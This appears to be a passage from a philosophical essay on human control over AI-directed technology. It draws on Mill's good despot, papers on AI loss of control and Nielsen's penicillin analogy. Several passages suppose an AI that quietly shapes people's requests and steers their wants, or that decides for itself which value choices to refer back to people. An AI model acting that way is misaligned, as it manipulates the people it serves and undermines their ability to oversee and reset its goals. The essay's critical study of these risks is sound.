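In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill supposed, for the sake of argument, that a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" made excellent laws and managed everything well. Mill thought the people themselves would still decline, because few would bother to think about public questions when their thinking had no effect. They would also care less about one another, since "the food of feeling is action". The despot could permit a free press and local councils, but people would know he could take them away.

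Mill's argument is also about results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who defend democracy by its effects commonly claim that it improves its participants' character as well as producing relatively good laws. Arneson could therefore accept Mill's argument if the facts supported it. Mill's own evidence is poor because it relies on contrasting Greece and Rome with "Oriental" peoples he considered stagnant. Many people also think hard about chess or ancient history without expecting to affect public life.

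*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes a more extreme loss of control, in which people become "happy slaves" who let an AI choose their dinner, job, partner and vote. The paper argues that their lives would lose any coherent meaning. This is plausible for someone who has given up every decision. But people with no influence over the direction of technology, such as battery research, could still choose whom to marry and how to live.

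Mill's argument works better as a warning about later consequences. He thought the mild rule of Augustus left the Romans too passive to resist the tyranny of Tiberius. If an AI's owners changed its aims after a century of good results, people might have lost the habits they needed to object.

### Settling aims and limits but not the science

People could also choose the aims of technology and the limits on it, and leave the science to AI. Mol (2026), in *How to be a scientist in the age of AI*, takes a similar position on academic research. He thinks that even if computers produced all the answers, people should decide which questions are important and understand the answers to them. Otherwise, he fears, a small educated elite with powerful computers would run society, and hardly anyone else could check what they said.

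Heidari and Mohseni want researchers to have authority over hypotheses and methods too. But if AI is reliable, people could leave those to it and avoid technical mistakes that it would not make, while keeping the choices that better data can't settle.

Some choices about what to aim for look technical. Suppose one vaccine prevents 90% of hospital admissions but few mild infections, and another prevents 70% of both. The first would do better in a trial that measured hospital admissions, but the second could do better in one that measured all infections. A government that asked only for "the best vaccine" would let whoever designed the trial decide which outcome mattered more.

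People could tell the AI to refer such choices to them, but it would then decide which choices to refer. They could check a sample of the choices it made itself, provided someone knew enough to recognise a value judgement in a trial design. So even on this view, people would need some scientific understanding, though much less than they would need to do the research.

People would also need to be able to revisit their decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset goals. A society that wrote down its aims once and then left everything to AI would have used that capacity only once. The paper also warns that many sensible acts of delegation can together cause humanity to lose that control.

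### Who has harnessed whom

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay, Michael Nielsen considered superintelligent machines that had little reason to dominate people because the two did not compete for resources. He suggested that people might harness these machines as they had harnessed the Penicillium fungus, though he added that the fungus could also be said to have harnessed people.

Drug companies grow the fungus in large tanks, feed it sugar and protect it from competing microbes, and people get penicillin in return. Both benefit, so we can't tell from the benefits which of them is in control. The steering test shows that people are, because they bred strains that made far more penicillin when they wanted more, and they would empty the tanks if they stopped wanting it. The fungus thrives without directing anything, and people whom an AI served well could be in the same position.

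People might find it hard to recognise that they had lost the direction of technology, because they would get what they asked for even if the AI had shaped their requests. Vinge replied to Nielsen that people might not realise a superintelligence was intelligent, and might take it for "just another force of nature". Mill thought a good despot's subjects would similarly treat unwelcome results as "visitations of Nature". People who saw technology this way would not think to ask who directed it.

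The townspeople could test their control by asking for something the AI had never suggested and seeing whether the research changed. This would show whether their requests had any effect, but not where their wants came from. To investigate that, several towns could write down their research priorities before consulting the AI and compare them with their priorities afterwards. If the towns' priorities had become much more alike, the AI might have steered them all towards the same wants, or it might have told them all the same useful facts. The townspeople could find it very hard to tell which had happened.
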